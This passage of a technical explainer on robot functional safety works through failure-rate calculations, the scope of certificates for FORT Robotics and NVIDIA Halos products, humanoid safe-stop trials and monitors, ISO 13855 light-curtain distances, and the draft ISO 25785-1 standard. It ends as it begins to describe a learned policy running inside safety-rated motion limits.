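where B10D is the number of operations by which 10 per cent of such contactors have failed dangerously, and n is the number of operations per year. If B10D is a million, a contactor that switches once an hour has an MTTFD of about 1,140 years, and one that switches every minute has only 19. A plant that uses its emergency-stop contactors to start and stop the line all day can't use the figure for an occasional emergency.

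Calculated under IEC 62061 instead of ISO 13849-1, the same two contactors come to 7.30 × 10⁻⁹, five times as much, and the whole chain comes to 1.24 × 10⁻⁸. The figures are higher partly because the IEC calculation assumes that 10 per cent of failures affect both contactors at once. The chain still qualifies for SIL 3, but a buyer comparing two products should check that both manufacturers used the same standard.

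If the stop signal has to cross a radio link, and the safety-rated electronics at its two ends add 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour (an invented but plausible figure), the total becomes about 1.735 × 10⁻⁸. That is well over twice the original, and the link accounts for 58 per cent of it. The total is still far below the PL e limit of 1 × 10⁻⁷. The chain keeps PL e as long as the link itself has that level, because a chain can't have a higher level than its lowest-rated part.

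### Why one unrated part removes the total

In the last column, an ordinary computer on the robot replaces the contactors. It receives the stop message and commands the motors to stop, which is roughly how Ding and colleagues' test cell with a humanoid robot works. Detection and evaluation still add up to 5.906 × 10⁻⁹, but the computer adds an unknown amount, so nobody can claim a performance level for the stop.

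An engineer might estimate the computer's missing failure rate from its manufacturer's figures. If the average time between hardware failures is ten years, and every failure counts as dangerous, the rate is 1.14 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That would far exceed the rate for the rest of the chain and put the whole chain at PL a. Even PL a would be too generous, because the estimate leaves out frozen programs, faulty updates and tasks that run too late. The makers of an ordinary computer didn't follow the development rules that the standards set to prevent such failures.

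Testing can't quickly fill the gap either. Ding and colleagues interrupted the link to their robot in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable standstill every time. Twelve successes in twelve trials are encouraging, but at 95 per cent confidence they are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

An unrated part undermines a safety function only if its failure could prevent the stop. An ordinary network switch can carry safety messages as a black channel because a safety-rated receiver stops the motor if they fail to arrive. In the humanoid cell, however, the receiver itself is unrated. With a fixed arm, an integrator can often solve this problem by wiring the safety PLC's outputs directly to the drives' STO inputs. The motors then lose torque even if the ordinary computer crashes or ignores every message. This solution is harder to use on a robot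 that has to balance, because it would fall over when its motors lost torque.

### The same limits for every command

None of these functions checks where a command came from. STO removes the gate drivers' power whether the drive was following a technician, an intruder or a learned policy. This is a strength because the safety path doesn't depend on passwords, signatures and software that an attacker or a bug might have compromised. The speed limit applies to a learned policy even if the policy isn't certified, and replacing the policy with a newer model doesn't change the speed limit's PFHD.

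The protection depends on the source of the commands being unable to change the safety settings. If the computer that runs a policy can also raise the speed limit or turn off a position limit, a fault in that computer can both cause a dangerous movement and remove the protection against it.

The drawback is that a limit allows harmful commands as well as sensible ones, provided they stay within it. With a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second, the arm may move at 240 towards a shelf, a beaker of acid or somebody's hand, unless another safety function covers that hazard. The integrator has to choose limits based on the worst command they would allow, even if the robot's normal program never sends anything close to it.

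## What a platform's safety certificate covers

Makers of command platforms often advertise them as "SIL 3 certified". The phrase leaves out which safety function has that level, who assessed it and under what conditions. Most platforms carry both stop signals and ordinary motion commands, so a buyer can easily assume the level applies to both.

TÜV SÜD's certificate for the PNOZmulti 2, a safety controller from the German company Pilz, lists the company, the model and the edition of each standard. It gives the level as "up to SIL 3" because a machine builder can also use the controller in less demanding functions. An earlier TÜV SÜD certificate for the same product makes the test report and the user documentation a mandatory part of the certificate. The product complies only if it meets the specifications in that report.

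A certificate can also cover just part of a device. In a report published by Siemens, TÜV SÜD (2019) lists the elements of a fail-safe control system that its certificate includes. One is a processor unit whose operating system has no safety role. The unit detects faults by running the safety program in two different forms and comparing the results, so the program can have a SIL even though the operating system has none.

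Some certificates cover a company's development process rather than a product. For example, the certification company exida assessed how Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories develops secure products. The certificate applies to that process as it was when exida evaluated it.

### Five modes and two relays

FORT Robotics, a company in Philadelphia, makes wireless stop buttons and remote controls for robots, vehicles and heavy machinery. Its Vehicle Safety Controller is a receiver mounted on the machine. The controller is an older product, but FORT's *Wireless E-Stop Datasheet* (2026) still lists it as the receiver for the company's basic stop button. FORT's *Vehicle Safety Controller Hardware Manual* (2021) explains how the controller works.

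The receiver has two kinds of output. A data connection passes the handset's joystick and button values to the robot's computer. Two relays can cut power to the motors, either directly for small loads or by opening the machine's emergency-stop circuit. With a joystick handset, the system has five modes:

| Mode | When it applies | Joystick and button values | Relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | The handset isn't connected, or someone has triggered an emergency stop | Zeroed | Open |
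| Remote | The handset has just connected | Zeroed | Closed |
| Operational | The operator is driving | Active | Closed |
| Menu | The operator is changing settings | Zeroed | Closed |
| Pause | The operator has pressed Pause, or the handset detects a fall, a wrong orientation or inactivity | Zeroed | Closed |

In Remote, Menu and Pause modes, the motors still have power. The zeroed joystick values keep the robot stationary only if its computer acts on them. Closed relays mean only that the receiver has detected no reason to stop, not that a safety function has acted, although the manual calls them a sign of a "safe state".

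Suppose a learned policy is driving a delivery robot, and a supervisor walking behind it drops the handset. The handset detects the fall and enters Pause mode, and the receiver sends zeros in place of the joystick values. The robot's computer doesn't use those values while the policy is driving, so the robot continues unless the integrator has written software that checks for Pause mode and stops the policy.

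Four events open the relays:

- Someone presses the emergency stop on the handset.
- Someone presses an emergency stop wired to the receiver.
- The robot's computer sends the receiver a stop message.
- The receiver loses its connection to the handset.

The relays close again only after someone has corrected and acknowledged the problem.

FORT doesn't claim the same reliability for all four. According to the manual, the wired stop loop is "designed to meet" category 3 and PL d. FORT Robotics' data sheets, including the *Safe Remote Control Datasheet* (2024), make the same claim for the handsets' emergency-stop function and add SIL 2. The stop message from the robot's computer is not safety-rated, because it depends on application software. The receiver can also trigger a stop if the computer sends nothing for 500 milliseconds, but this feature also depends on application software and is off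 by default.

The claims don't cover the joysticks. If a fault turns a slight push of the joystick into a full-speed command, the relays stay closed until someone presses a stop button or another safety function acts.

"Designed to meet" is also the manufacturer's own statement, and a buyer can't assume that an outside assessor has checked it. In April 2021, FORT removed the FMEDA (failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis) section from the manual. This analysis covers how each part can fail and whether the device would detect it, and integrators normally take a component's failure rates from it. To include the receiver in a PFHD calculation, they have to get the figures from FORT.

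### How the wiring and settings affect the stop

FORT Robotics' *Safe Remote Control System Hardware Manual* (2021) describes a simple installation in which the receiver sits between the handset and the robot's computer. When the receiver signals a stop, the computer has to put the robot into a safe state. If it is an ordinary computer, nobody can claim a performance level for the stop, for the same reason as in Ding and colleagues' humanoid test cell. FORT suggests this arrangement for existing machines that the owner wants to change as little as possible, but an owner who uses it with an ordinary computer loses the performance level, which may have been the reason for buying the receiver.

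An installer can keep the level by connecting the relays to a suitable emergency-stop circuit, but the manual makes mistakes easy because it describes the relay outputs during a stop as "asserted" in some places and "de-asserted" in others. The connector table clearly shows that open contacts mean stop. An installer should still press the button and measure the contacts.

Response time depends on the settings. According to the data sheets, the handset by default transmits every 35 milliseconds and the receiver waits up to 332 milliseconds for a valid message, so the receiver can miss about nine messages in a row before it stops the robot. The 2021 handset manual gives 385 milliseconds as the worst case for the emergency-stop button. A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second covers 77 centimetres in that time, before it begins to brake.

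The user can change the timeout, but shortening it to react faster to a real loss of contact makes needless stops more likely. Adding handsets and receivers also affects the choice of timeout. FORT Robotics says its 900 MHz system typically supports up to 12 devices, with the exact limit depending on the customer's safety analysis and timeout requirements.

### The Endpoint Controller's SIL 3 certificate

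FORT Robotics (2023) announced in September that exida had certified its newer Endpoint Controller to SIL 3 under IEC 61508. According to the company, the device can send or receive two separate safety commands at SIL 3 over Ethernet or Wi-Fi. One device can stay in contact with up to 30 machines. A button, a light curtain or a fire alarm can trigger a command.

"Certified" is a stronger claim than "designed to meet" because it means an outside company has assessed the product. FORT's chief technology officer overstated the certification by saying it means the device "will work as intended, when intended". SIL 3 still allows a safety function almost one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, and the certificate can't show that an integrator has chosen the right function.

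The announcement mentions emergency stops, pauses, crawling and fire alarms as uses for the commands. An integrator with two commands might use one for an emergency stop and the other to make robots crawl when someone enters an aisle. Even if the crawl command arrives with SIL 3 reliability, the robot's ordinary software could fail to slow the wheels. Protecting the person therefore also requires a safety-rated speed limit on the robot.

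The 30-machine capacity does not raise the safety level. When 30 robots share one sender, a dangerous failure in it may leave all of them moving after someone presses its button, and a loss of power may stop them all at once, perhaps with one blocking a fire exit. The risk assessment has to cover both cases.

FORT Robotics' *Fort EPC User Manual*, version 1.6.0, covers the Endpoint Controller and its matching remote control. Its latest listed release is from October 2023, a month after the announcement, yet the heading of its IEC 61508 section describes a "SIL-2 Device". The heading may be left over from an earlier version or refer to a particular configuration. A buyer should ask for exida's certificate and assessment report, and check that they cover the hardware and firmware on offer.

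The guide puts joystick and button data in a chapter on CAN, a common vehicle network, and safety inputs and outputs in a separate appendix. Marketing can blur this distinction. The Packaging Technology Today headline *FORT's Safe Remote Control Pro Brings SIL 3–Certified Safety and Control* seems to cover both stopping and driving, but the article applies the certification to the built-in emergency-stop button. The same remote can switch a vehicle between manual and autonomous mode. If a switching error could injure someone, that function needs its own safety integrity level.

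A dedicated stop button is easier to judge because it has one main job. In January 2026, FORT introduced the Wireless E-Stop Pro, which works with the Endpoint Controller. A third party has certified it to SIL 3, according to the announcement *FORT Robotics Launches Wireless E-Stop Pro* (AgriTechTomorrow, 2026). The basic Wireless E-Stop carries only the "designed to meet" claim, so a buyer who confuses the two could get a lower SIL and no outside certificate.

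Security needs separate evidence. FORT describes the Endpoint Controller as tamper-proof, and the user guide has sections on secure start-up, updates and communication. Control Design's *How autonomous machinery is driving wireless safety* (2023) notes that exida also assesses products against the industrial security standard IEC 62443, but the certificate FORT announced is for IEC 61508 and doesn't cover the device's resistance to an attacker with a stolen password.

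### Teleoperation and onboard sensing

FORT's 2026 "Trust Layer" adds onboard sensing and teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely. The Endpoint Controller's certificate doesn't automatically extend to either.

In teleoperation, the emergency stop and the automatic stop after a lost connection are the obvious parts to certify. Steering commands and video usually belong to the command path. If the video freezes, it can show the operator an empty aisle after someone has walked into it. The automatic stop will not trigger if the stop signal uses a separate connection that still works. An integrator therefore needs to know whether a safety-rated function detects old images and what the robot does when it finds them.

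An onboard sensor is part of the command path if it only prompts the navigation software to steer around people. If it can trigger a stop without that software when it detects a person, it may be part of a safety function. A useful certificate would then list the performance level, the smallest object the sensor reliably detects, its range and its response time. It should also list the permitted conditions, since a sensor that works in a bright warehouse may miss people in rain or dust.

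### NVIDIA Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026. Halos provides the computer inside the robot and the software its applications run on, whereas FORT's products mainly connect operators and safety devices to machines. The computer, IGX Thor, runs AI models on its main processors. NVIDIA says it also contains a physically isolated *safety island* with its own power, clocks and connections.

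NVIDIA calls the safety island "SIL 3 capable", which means that a designer can use it as part of a SIL 3 safety function. The complete function, such as stopping the robot, meets SIL 3 only if the rest of the chain and the application software also qualify.

Halos also includes a link that carries data between the computer and the robot's sensors and actuators. It has two kinds of protection:

- **MACsec**, a security standard for Ethernet, authenticates the connected devices and encrypts their data. It can keep an unknown device from posing as the robot's camera, but it can't tell whether a genuine camera has a dirty lens.
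- **A SIL 2 safety protocol** detects errors in the messages from one end of the link to the other. A safety function that relies on this protocol can't normally claim more than SIL 2, even if the safety island at one end is capable of SIL 3.

NVIDIA says its base operating system, Halos Core, is certified to automotive safety standards, and offers it to robot developers as early access. The company says its robotics middleware, which connects a robot's programs, is available but not yet for safety applications. A developer could therefore buy a Halos computer and run a program on it that has no safety rating.

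A robot maker can ask NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to check whether it has integrated the Halos safety, AI and cybersecurity requirements correctly. The lab issues an inspection certificate and a report, which the maker takes to a separate company, such as TÜV Rheinland or exida, for certification of the final system. Agility Robotics is using this process for its humanoid robot Digit.

The lab is accredited as an inspection body, but outside assessment is important because NVIDIA also sells the platform that the lab inspects. The existing assessments of Halos can save time because the certifier doesn't have to examine the whole platform again, though it still has to examine what the robot maker added. More than 40 companies, including FORT and Boston Dynamics, belong to the lab's programme, but membership doesn't mean their products are certified.

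### The safety manual

IEC 61508 requires the supplier of a component to provide a *safety manual*, which sets out how to use the component without losing its safety level. It typically covers wiring, environmental limits, failure rates, response times, tests and permitted settings. An integrator who ignores these conditions can't rely on the certificate, even if the component works perfectly.

SEW-Eurodrive's *Requirements for the external safety controller*, from the manual for a motor drive, requires that resetting the emergency-stop button not restart the machine. It also requires a safety relay or safety controller between the button and the drive, so a builder who wires the button straight to the drive is using it outside the conditions of its certification.

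The Endpoint Controller guide contains several conditions of this kind:

- **Maintenance.** Its failure rates assume good maintenance. It also specifies *proof tests*, which someone carries out at intervals to find faults that the device's own tests miss.
- **External relays.** It recommends relays from six other manufacturers. Where an integrator uses one, it is part of the safety function and needs its own failure data.
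- **Reset.** The integrator can choose automatic or manual reset, depending on whether someone could be in the danger zone undetected.
- **Safety configuration.** Users choose the safety settings in FORT's cloud software and transfer them to the device. A person who assigns a button to the wrong robot can leave the right one running, although every certified part works.

Conditions can also apply to software. Danfoss' *PLUS+1 Safety Controllers SC0XX-1XX Safety Controller Family Safety Manual* (2019) includes requirements for the programs customers write. Its revision history lists four revisions to these requirements between 2015 and 2019, so a team still using the first edition, from December 2014, would have missed them all. SEW-Eurodrive's *Underlying standards* tells users to check which editions of the standards appear on the certificate or the declaration of conformity.

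### From a certified component to a safe robot

A component certificate shows that a device can do its part of a safety function. It doesn't show that the robot has the right safety functions or that the other components will do their part. Emerson states in the manual for a safety module that can be used up to PL e and SIL 3 that the level a machine reaches depends on the other components in the function.

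According to Kollmorgen's *KAS/SafePLC2/AKD2G*, the machine builder has to identify the risks, set a level for each safety function and make sure the function performs as intended. A supplier can't do this in advance because it doesn't know where the customer will use the robot. The same stop may be fast enough for a cart that carries towels and too slow for a forklift.

A robot can also be safe with an uncertified controller. Realtime Robotics' *Safety and Precautions* warns that the company's motion-planning controller is not safety-certified and that the end user is responsible for the system's safety. An integrator can use such a controller to plan movements if a separate safety path stops the arm when necessary. The warning is more useful than a vague "SIL 3" label because the integrator knows that the controller can't be part of that safety path.

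Certification of a complete robot covers more of the chain, including its brakes, drives and onboard sensors, but it can't account for every site. A certified mobile robot may carry a load that lengthens its stopping distance, or work beside a staircase that its designers never considered. The integrator has to compare the site with the conditions on the robot's certificate and assess any differences.

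Suppose an integrator installs an Endpoint Controller on a warehouse robot so that a wall button can stop it. Calculating the PFHD is only part of the work. The integrator also has to test the installed function:

1. **Press the button** with the robot at its highest speed and carrying its heaviest permitted load, on the slipperiest floor it will use. Measure the time and distance from the press to standstill, not just until the relay opens.
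2. **Break the connection** by switching off the wireless access point, and repeat the test where the signal is weakest.
3. **Create faults** in the wiring and the external relay, such as a short circuit in one channel. Check that the robot still stops and that it won't restart until someone has repaired the fault.
4. **Keep the ordinary software commanding motion** throughout the stop. With a learned policy, this means letting the policy continue to send targets while the safety path removes power.
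5. **Release and reset the button.** The robot should stay still until someone gives a separate start command, and the policy's old targets should not count as that command.
6. **Record the configuration**, including the firmware versions, the timeout and the assignment of buttons to robots. Without this record, a technician who replaces the Endpoint Controller two years later can't tell whether the new one has the settings that the integrator tested.

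## What the robot does when permission is withdrawn

A robot can lose permission to move while it is working properly and nobody is near it. An operator's lease may run out, or a fleet server may cancel a job that a learned policy has half finished. Stopping at once can leave an arm holding a heavy part over a walkway, and a robot that has to balance may fall if the stop cuts its power. The integrator therefore has to decide in advance how each task may end.

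### Withdrawn permission, faults and hazards

If someone withdraws permission when there is no hazard or fault, the sensors, brakes and software still work, and the robot often has time to put its load down. When there is a hazard, such as a person stepping through a light curtain, the robot has to stop quickly, whatever it is doing. After a fault such as a broken position sensor, the arm's position may be unknown, so even a movement meant to make things safer could go wrong.

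Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, draws this distinction and points out that physical actions are "not atomic". In computing, an atomic operation happens completely or not at all. A bank's database can cancel a half-finished payment and restore both balances, but a robot that has poured out half a beaker of acid can't undo the pour.

An action can also be safe without being authorised. If an arm keeps packing boxes for a cancelled order, slowly and behind a closed fence, the safety functions will not stop it. The withdrawal then has to reach the motors through the command path, which usually has no performance level. If continuing could injure someone, the integrator also needs a safety function that stops the robot when permission is withdrawn.

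### Approved exit states

Gill-Lakhowal wants automation teams to define *approved exit states*, the conditions in which a robot may end up after losing permission. Suppose an arm on a wheeled base moves 15-kilogram batteries from a rack to a bench. Its exit plan might look like this:

| When permission ends | Approved exit | Problem with freezing instead |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the rack with an empty gripper | Stop, but clear any doorway first | The robot could block an escape route |
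| Gripping a battery that is still on the rack | Open the gripper and back away | Nobody else can use the rack |
| Carrying a battery | Lower it onto the nearest marked surface | The battery hangs over the aisle until someone comes |
| Pushing a battery into its holder | Finish pushing | A loose battery could fall out later |

To reach most of these states, the robot has to move after its permission has ended. The plant therefore has to grant a small amount of authority in advance, for example five seconds of movement along a tested path. Without a time limit, a faulty program could keep moving the robot indefinitely as part of its exit. If the server withdrew permission because an attacker had taken over the policy's computer, that computer can't be trusted to carry out the exit. A program stored in the robot controller could do it instead. A protective stop or an emergency stop must still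 override the exit, because a person may walk in while the arm is lowering the battery.

Many plants already have some exits. PackML, a standard set of operating states for packaging machines, has separate sequences for holding, stopping and aborting, and ISA-88 is a similar standard for batch processes such as mixing chemicals. Valves often have a spring that moves them to a *fail position*, open or closed, when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking how much these exits cover. For example, a packaging machine's stop sequence may be written for products that are either on the belt or off it, and have no step for one hanging from a gripper.

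Gill-Lakhowal also recommends recording who approved each exit, what authority existed throughout the action, and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuator. That speed is easy to overestimate. A server can revoke a lease in milliseconds, but if the controller still carries out one second of queued targets, an arm moving at half a metre per second travels another 50 centimetres.

To test the plan, Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing authorisation at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Random timing helps because engineers who choose the moments themselves tend to choose ones they have already planned for. However, finding a brief problem this way can take many tests. If the battery is half out of the gripper for half a second in a 20-second cycle, each random test has a 1 in 40 chance of landing in that half-second. It takes about 120 tests to have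 a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, so engineers should add tests around every grasp and release.

### Safe states that need power

Most machine safety relies on the machine being *fail-passive*, meaning it becomes safe when it loses power. A walking robot has no safe unpowered state, which Ding and colleagues call the *fail-passive gap*. Standing upright is an *active safe state*, because the motors and balancing software must keep working to maintain it.

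Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. An 80-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres releases about 550 joules. A Class I industrial robot at its limits of mass and speed has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy. Brandt warns in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a power failure, a defect or a software error can cause a fall. Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, whose arms compete with humanoids for factory work, but Ding and colleagues at Siemens describe the same danger.

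A faster stop is usually safer for a fixed arm, but a walking robot that halts too abruptly can tip too far to recover and fall over. Its stopping time also depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues therefore say that safety distances must use the longest stopping time, which is for a robot caught on one foot.

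The balancing software could also fail during or after the stop. Until someone can quantify its failure rate, Ding and colleagues suggest limiting the robot to walking speeds it can recover from, and treating balancing faults as fall hazards that need physical protection. A fence provides that protection if it stands farther from the robot than the robot can fall.

Some manufacturers try to make the fall less dangerous or prevent it. The founder of Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that the company's 80-kilogram humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Dexmate puts its robots on wheeled bases, with the battery and electronics mounted low. A heavy wheeled base restores most of the fail-passive safe state, but it can't handle stairs or rough ground.

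### The Siemens humanoid cell

In Ding and colleagues' test cell, a Unitree G1 carries a one-inch cube between two stations on a conveyor. The workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor encloses most of it, and a light curtain guards the open side.

Every device outside the robot that detects a person or decides to stop the robot is certified: the light curtain, the emergency stop, the input module and the safety PLC. The stop signal travels over a wireless PROFIsafe link to a software PLC on the robot's Linux computer. The software PLC then commands the robot's walking software to halt and stand. Neither the computer nor the walking software is safety-rated. A laser scanner on the robot also stops it in front of obstacles, but Ding and colleagues leave the scanner out of their safety argument because nobody has established its performance level.

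Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the robot's stop to category 1, although category 2 fits better if the robot stays powered while it stands.

The software PLC makes the uncertified part easier to locate but leaves it uncertified. To certify this stop, a robot maker would need safety-rated hardware to run the receiving program, and evidence that the walking software follows that program's commands and keeps the robot balanced.

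### What twelve trials can show

Ding and colleagues cut communication by switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired connection behind the access point, and stopping the safety PLC's processor. They did each three times, and the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time.

The twelve clean trials show that the robot can detect a lost link and stand still without any further message, but they provide much less evidence about how often it would fail to do so. They can't rule out a failure rate of 22 per cent, and that figure applies only if all four methods are equally risky. For any one method, three clean trials can't rule out a rate of 63 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean trials under conditions that match real use.

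In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) tested a different stopping controller on a real G1, with 30 attempts for each of five motions. They counted three failures on the motion that their software rated easiest. A robot that fails one stop in ten still has a 28 per cent chance of passing twelve trials in a row. Their counts are also uncertain, because they inferred the falls from their prediction software's output rather than from a record of the robot's position.

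The slowest of the twelve Siemens trials also took longer than expected, at 1.3 seconds. The worst-case figure was 1.21 seconds, the sum of the watchdog limit of 192 milliseconds, the longest receiving time of 20 milliseconds and the longest measured stop of 1,000 milliseconds. Ding and colleagues describe the results as matching their budget, but a worst-case figure that was exceeded within twelve trials isn't yet a reliable upper limit.

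The test plan has eight scenarios, with 20 to 30 trials each, including someone breaking the light curtain while the robot walks, picks up the cube or puts it down. So far, stopping results have been reported only for lost communication. Even 30 trials of a scenario without a failure could not rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

### How far away the light curtain has to stand

ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard as

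S = K × T + C

K is the person's assumed speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. T is the total time from detection to standstill. C allows for the distance a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues calculate C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. If d is 30, C is 128 millimetres.

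The table adds up the longest time for each stage of the Siemens cell. The first column uses the radio link's normal delay, and the second uses its watchdog limit.

| Stage | Normal radio delay | Watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety PLC | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Radio link | 39 ms | 192 ms |
| Robot's receiver | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to rest | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
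| **T** | **1,120 ms** | **1,273 ms** |
| K × T | 1,792 mm | 2,037 mm |
| **S, with C = 128 mm** | **1,920 mm** | **2,165 mm** |

Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the first column. The second column is the better basis for a safety distance because the robot tolerates a silent link for up to 192 milliseconds before it reacts, and a person may walk in during that time. The difference in distance is 245 millimetres.

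The formula assumes that the hazard stays where it is, but a humanoid may be walking towards the person. If it walks at 0.5 metres per second, it covers about 14 centimetres before it starts to brake and another 25 while it slows evenly to a stop. This raises the distance from 2.17 to about 2.55 metres. Ding and colleagues use a more cautious formula for the robot's advance:

advance = v × T + braking distance

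v is the robot's walking speed. T already includes the braking time, so the formula counts the braking phase twice and gives a total of about 3.05 metres. The extra margin is reasonable for a robot that may have to finish a step at full speed before it slows down.

The smallest of these distances is longer than the 1.5-metre side of the workspace. The integrator can move the curtain further out, keep the robot away from the open side, or make it walk more slowly. Faster electronics would help little, because the robot's own stop accounts for more than three quarters of the time. That stop also has no safety rating, so the calculated distance is only as reliable as the measurements of a few stops.

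### Predicting whether a stop will work

If some moments are bad ones to stop in, the robot could try to recognise them. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this on a G1 that picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another place and puts it down. In their scheme a stop hands control to a fallback controller, which brings the robot to a standing pose with its arms in a set position. For any state x of the robot, the network estimates

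V(x) = the probability that a stop starting from x reaches this pose in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint exceeding its limits

The states where V(x) is high enough make up the *safe-stoppable envelope*. The robot can use the estimate to trigger a stop itself just before it leaves the envelope.

To get training data, Sun and colleagues recorded states during the task, loaded them into a simulator and triggered the fallback controller there. They then trained the network, looked for the states it misjudged, and took more samples around those. With 7,339 samples, this method detected 87.9 per cent of the unsafe states in simulation. Uniform sampling needed 12,564 samples to reach 89.2 per cent.

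Stopping was unsafe in about 28 per cent of evenly sampled states in simulation and about 35 per cent of states recorded on the real robot. The risk peaked while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. In most of the unsafe simulated cases, the robot stayed upright with its feet in place, but its upper body hit something as the arms moved to their set position. The fallback controller had no information about the surroundings, so it could keep the robot balanced and still drive an arm into the conveyor.

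Differences between the tests may explain why these figures seem to clash with the twelve clean trials at Siemens. If a third of random moments were unsafe, twelve successes in a row would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. Ding and colleagues used a different stop and reported whether the robot toppled, while Sun and colleagues also counted collisions. An exit plan for a humanoid therefore has to specify what the arms do.

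On five new runs with the real robot, the network recognised 94.1 per cent of the unsafe states but only 70.0 per cent of the safe ones. If 35 per cent of states are unsafe, it would miss about 21 unsafe states and raise about 195 false alarms in every 1,000 states. A robot that stopped at every alarm would get little work done. In simulation, the network's detection of unsafe states fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent on floors with more grip than those it was trained on.

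Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor can satisfy the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, because its strictest setting detects over 99 per cent of unsafe states. That result comes from simulation, and the same setting recognised only 62 per cent of safe states. The detection rate also can't be compared directly with a SIL, which for machinery limits dangerous failures per hour. Suppose 35 per cent of states are unsafe, the monitor misses 0.6 per cent of those, and someone presses the stop button once a day at a random moment. The monitor would then let the robot make an unsafe stop about 9 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, roughly 90 times the limit for SIL 2. A SIL also requires a controlled development process, which an accuracy score can't replace. Three of the Siemens researchers worked on both papers, and in the later one they take the more cautious view that such a monitor can reduce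 the risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

Long and colleagues add software that estimates whether the robot can still stop upright. If it can't, the software switches the joints to a damped mode, in which they resist movement while the robot goes down. The software approves an upright stop only if two separate estimates have both been favourable for the last five control steps, a tenth of a second. In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 attempts from unfamiliar motions. The success rate stayed above 94 per cent at speeds below 2 metres per second and fell at higher speeds, with the limit of recovery at around 2 to 3 metres per second.

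In a separate test of 16,161 simulated stops, always trying to stop upright would have led to 797 failures. The software wrongly approved only 31 of these, or 3.9 per cent, but it also rejected 1,491 stops that would have worked. With the software, the robot would go down 2,288 times in all, nearly three times as often as without it, though mostly in the damped mode. This trade-off is worthwhile only if a damped fall is much less dangerous than a failed stop. Long and colleagues didn't measure the difference in danger, and it may be small for someone standing next to the robot.

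Long and colleagues' software uses only information about the robot's body, so it works across different tasks but can't predict that an arm will hit a conveyor. Sun and colleagues' monitor can predict this, but only for the task and surroundings it was trained on.

### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which may have legs or wheels and could become unstable without power. ISO lists it as a committee draft, which national standards bodies are reviewing. It was still a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a page from the Serbian standards body, ISS.

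Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) describes a three-year schedule that began in July 2025. Novanta takes part in the working group. Mint reports that the group expects to publish by mid-2028. A parallel European version is under way, and DIN gives its start date as 9 January 2026.

According to Novanta, the working group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. Manufacturers could use a certified balancing controller, a controlled collapse or an untried method. But an outcome such as "comes to a stable stop" means little without an agreed test, because one manufacturer might offer twelve successful trials as proof and another 3,000.

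The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out, so it doesn't cover homes. It excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, so the same humanoid could be covered when a learned policy steers it but not when a person does. It also leaves out the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal.

China is planning mandatory national standards for humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports a consultation from 3 to 9 December on proposals that include electrical and mechanical safety. The standards are still only planned, so manufacturers have no requirements to follow yet.

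ISO 25785-1 covers the robot itself. ISO will develop the requirements for integrating it into a workplace separately, as Part 2. Until Part 2 is published, an integrator placing a light curtain in front of a humanoid must rely on the general formula in ISO 13855 and whatever stopping times the manufacturer can supply.

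## Running a learned policy inside safety-rated limits

Functional-safety standards offer no accepted way to assign a performance level to a large learned policy. Robot builders therefore usually leave the policy unrated, keep it out of the safety path, and assume that it may output any command. Independent safety functions keep the robot within its motion limits.

This assumption simplifies the safety case because the integrator doesn't have to estimate how often the policy makes mistakes, though it seems harsh for a policy that has packed a million boxes without an accident. It also means that the cell needs more space or the arm has to move more slowly. Without a safety-rated speed limit, the cell needs room for the arm to stop from its top speed, even if the policy rarely moves it that fast.

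Research groups are developing versions of this design for different machines. Fraunhofer IKS, a German institute, developed a safety architecture for Hitachi that is meant to let industrial robots use AI-based controllers (*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion*, 2026). For cars, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor, built from formal rules, that keeps an AI component's output within a set range whatever happens inside the model. Heydari Shahna combined a neural network with a conventional controller on a heavy wheeled robot, under two safety layers with different authority (*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization*, 2025).

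The design works only if the policy can't interfere with the safety function or its settings. The policy and the safety function also need separate sensors, because glare on a shared camera can make the policy steer the robot towards a person and hide that person from the safety function at the same moment.

### One control cycle

Consider an arm that works beside a person and may move its gripper at no more than 250 millimetres per second. One cycle runs as follows:

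1. **Proposed action.** The policy takes in a camera image and outputs a target that would move the gripper at 400 millimetres per second.
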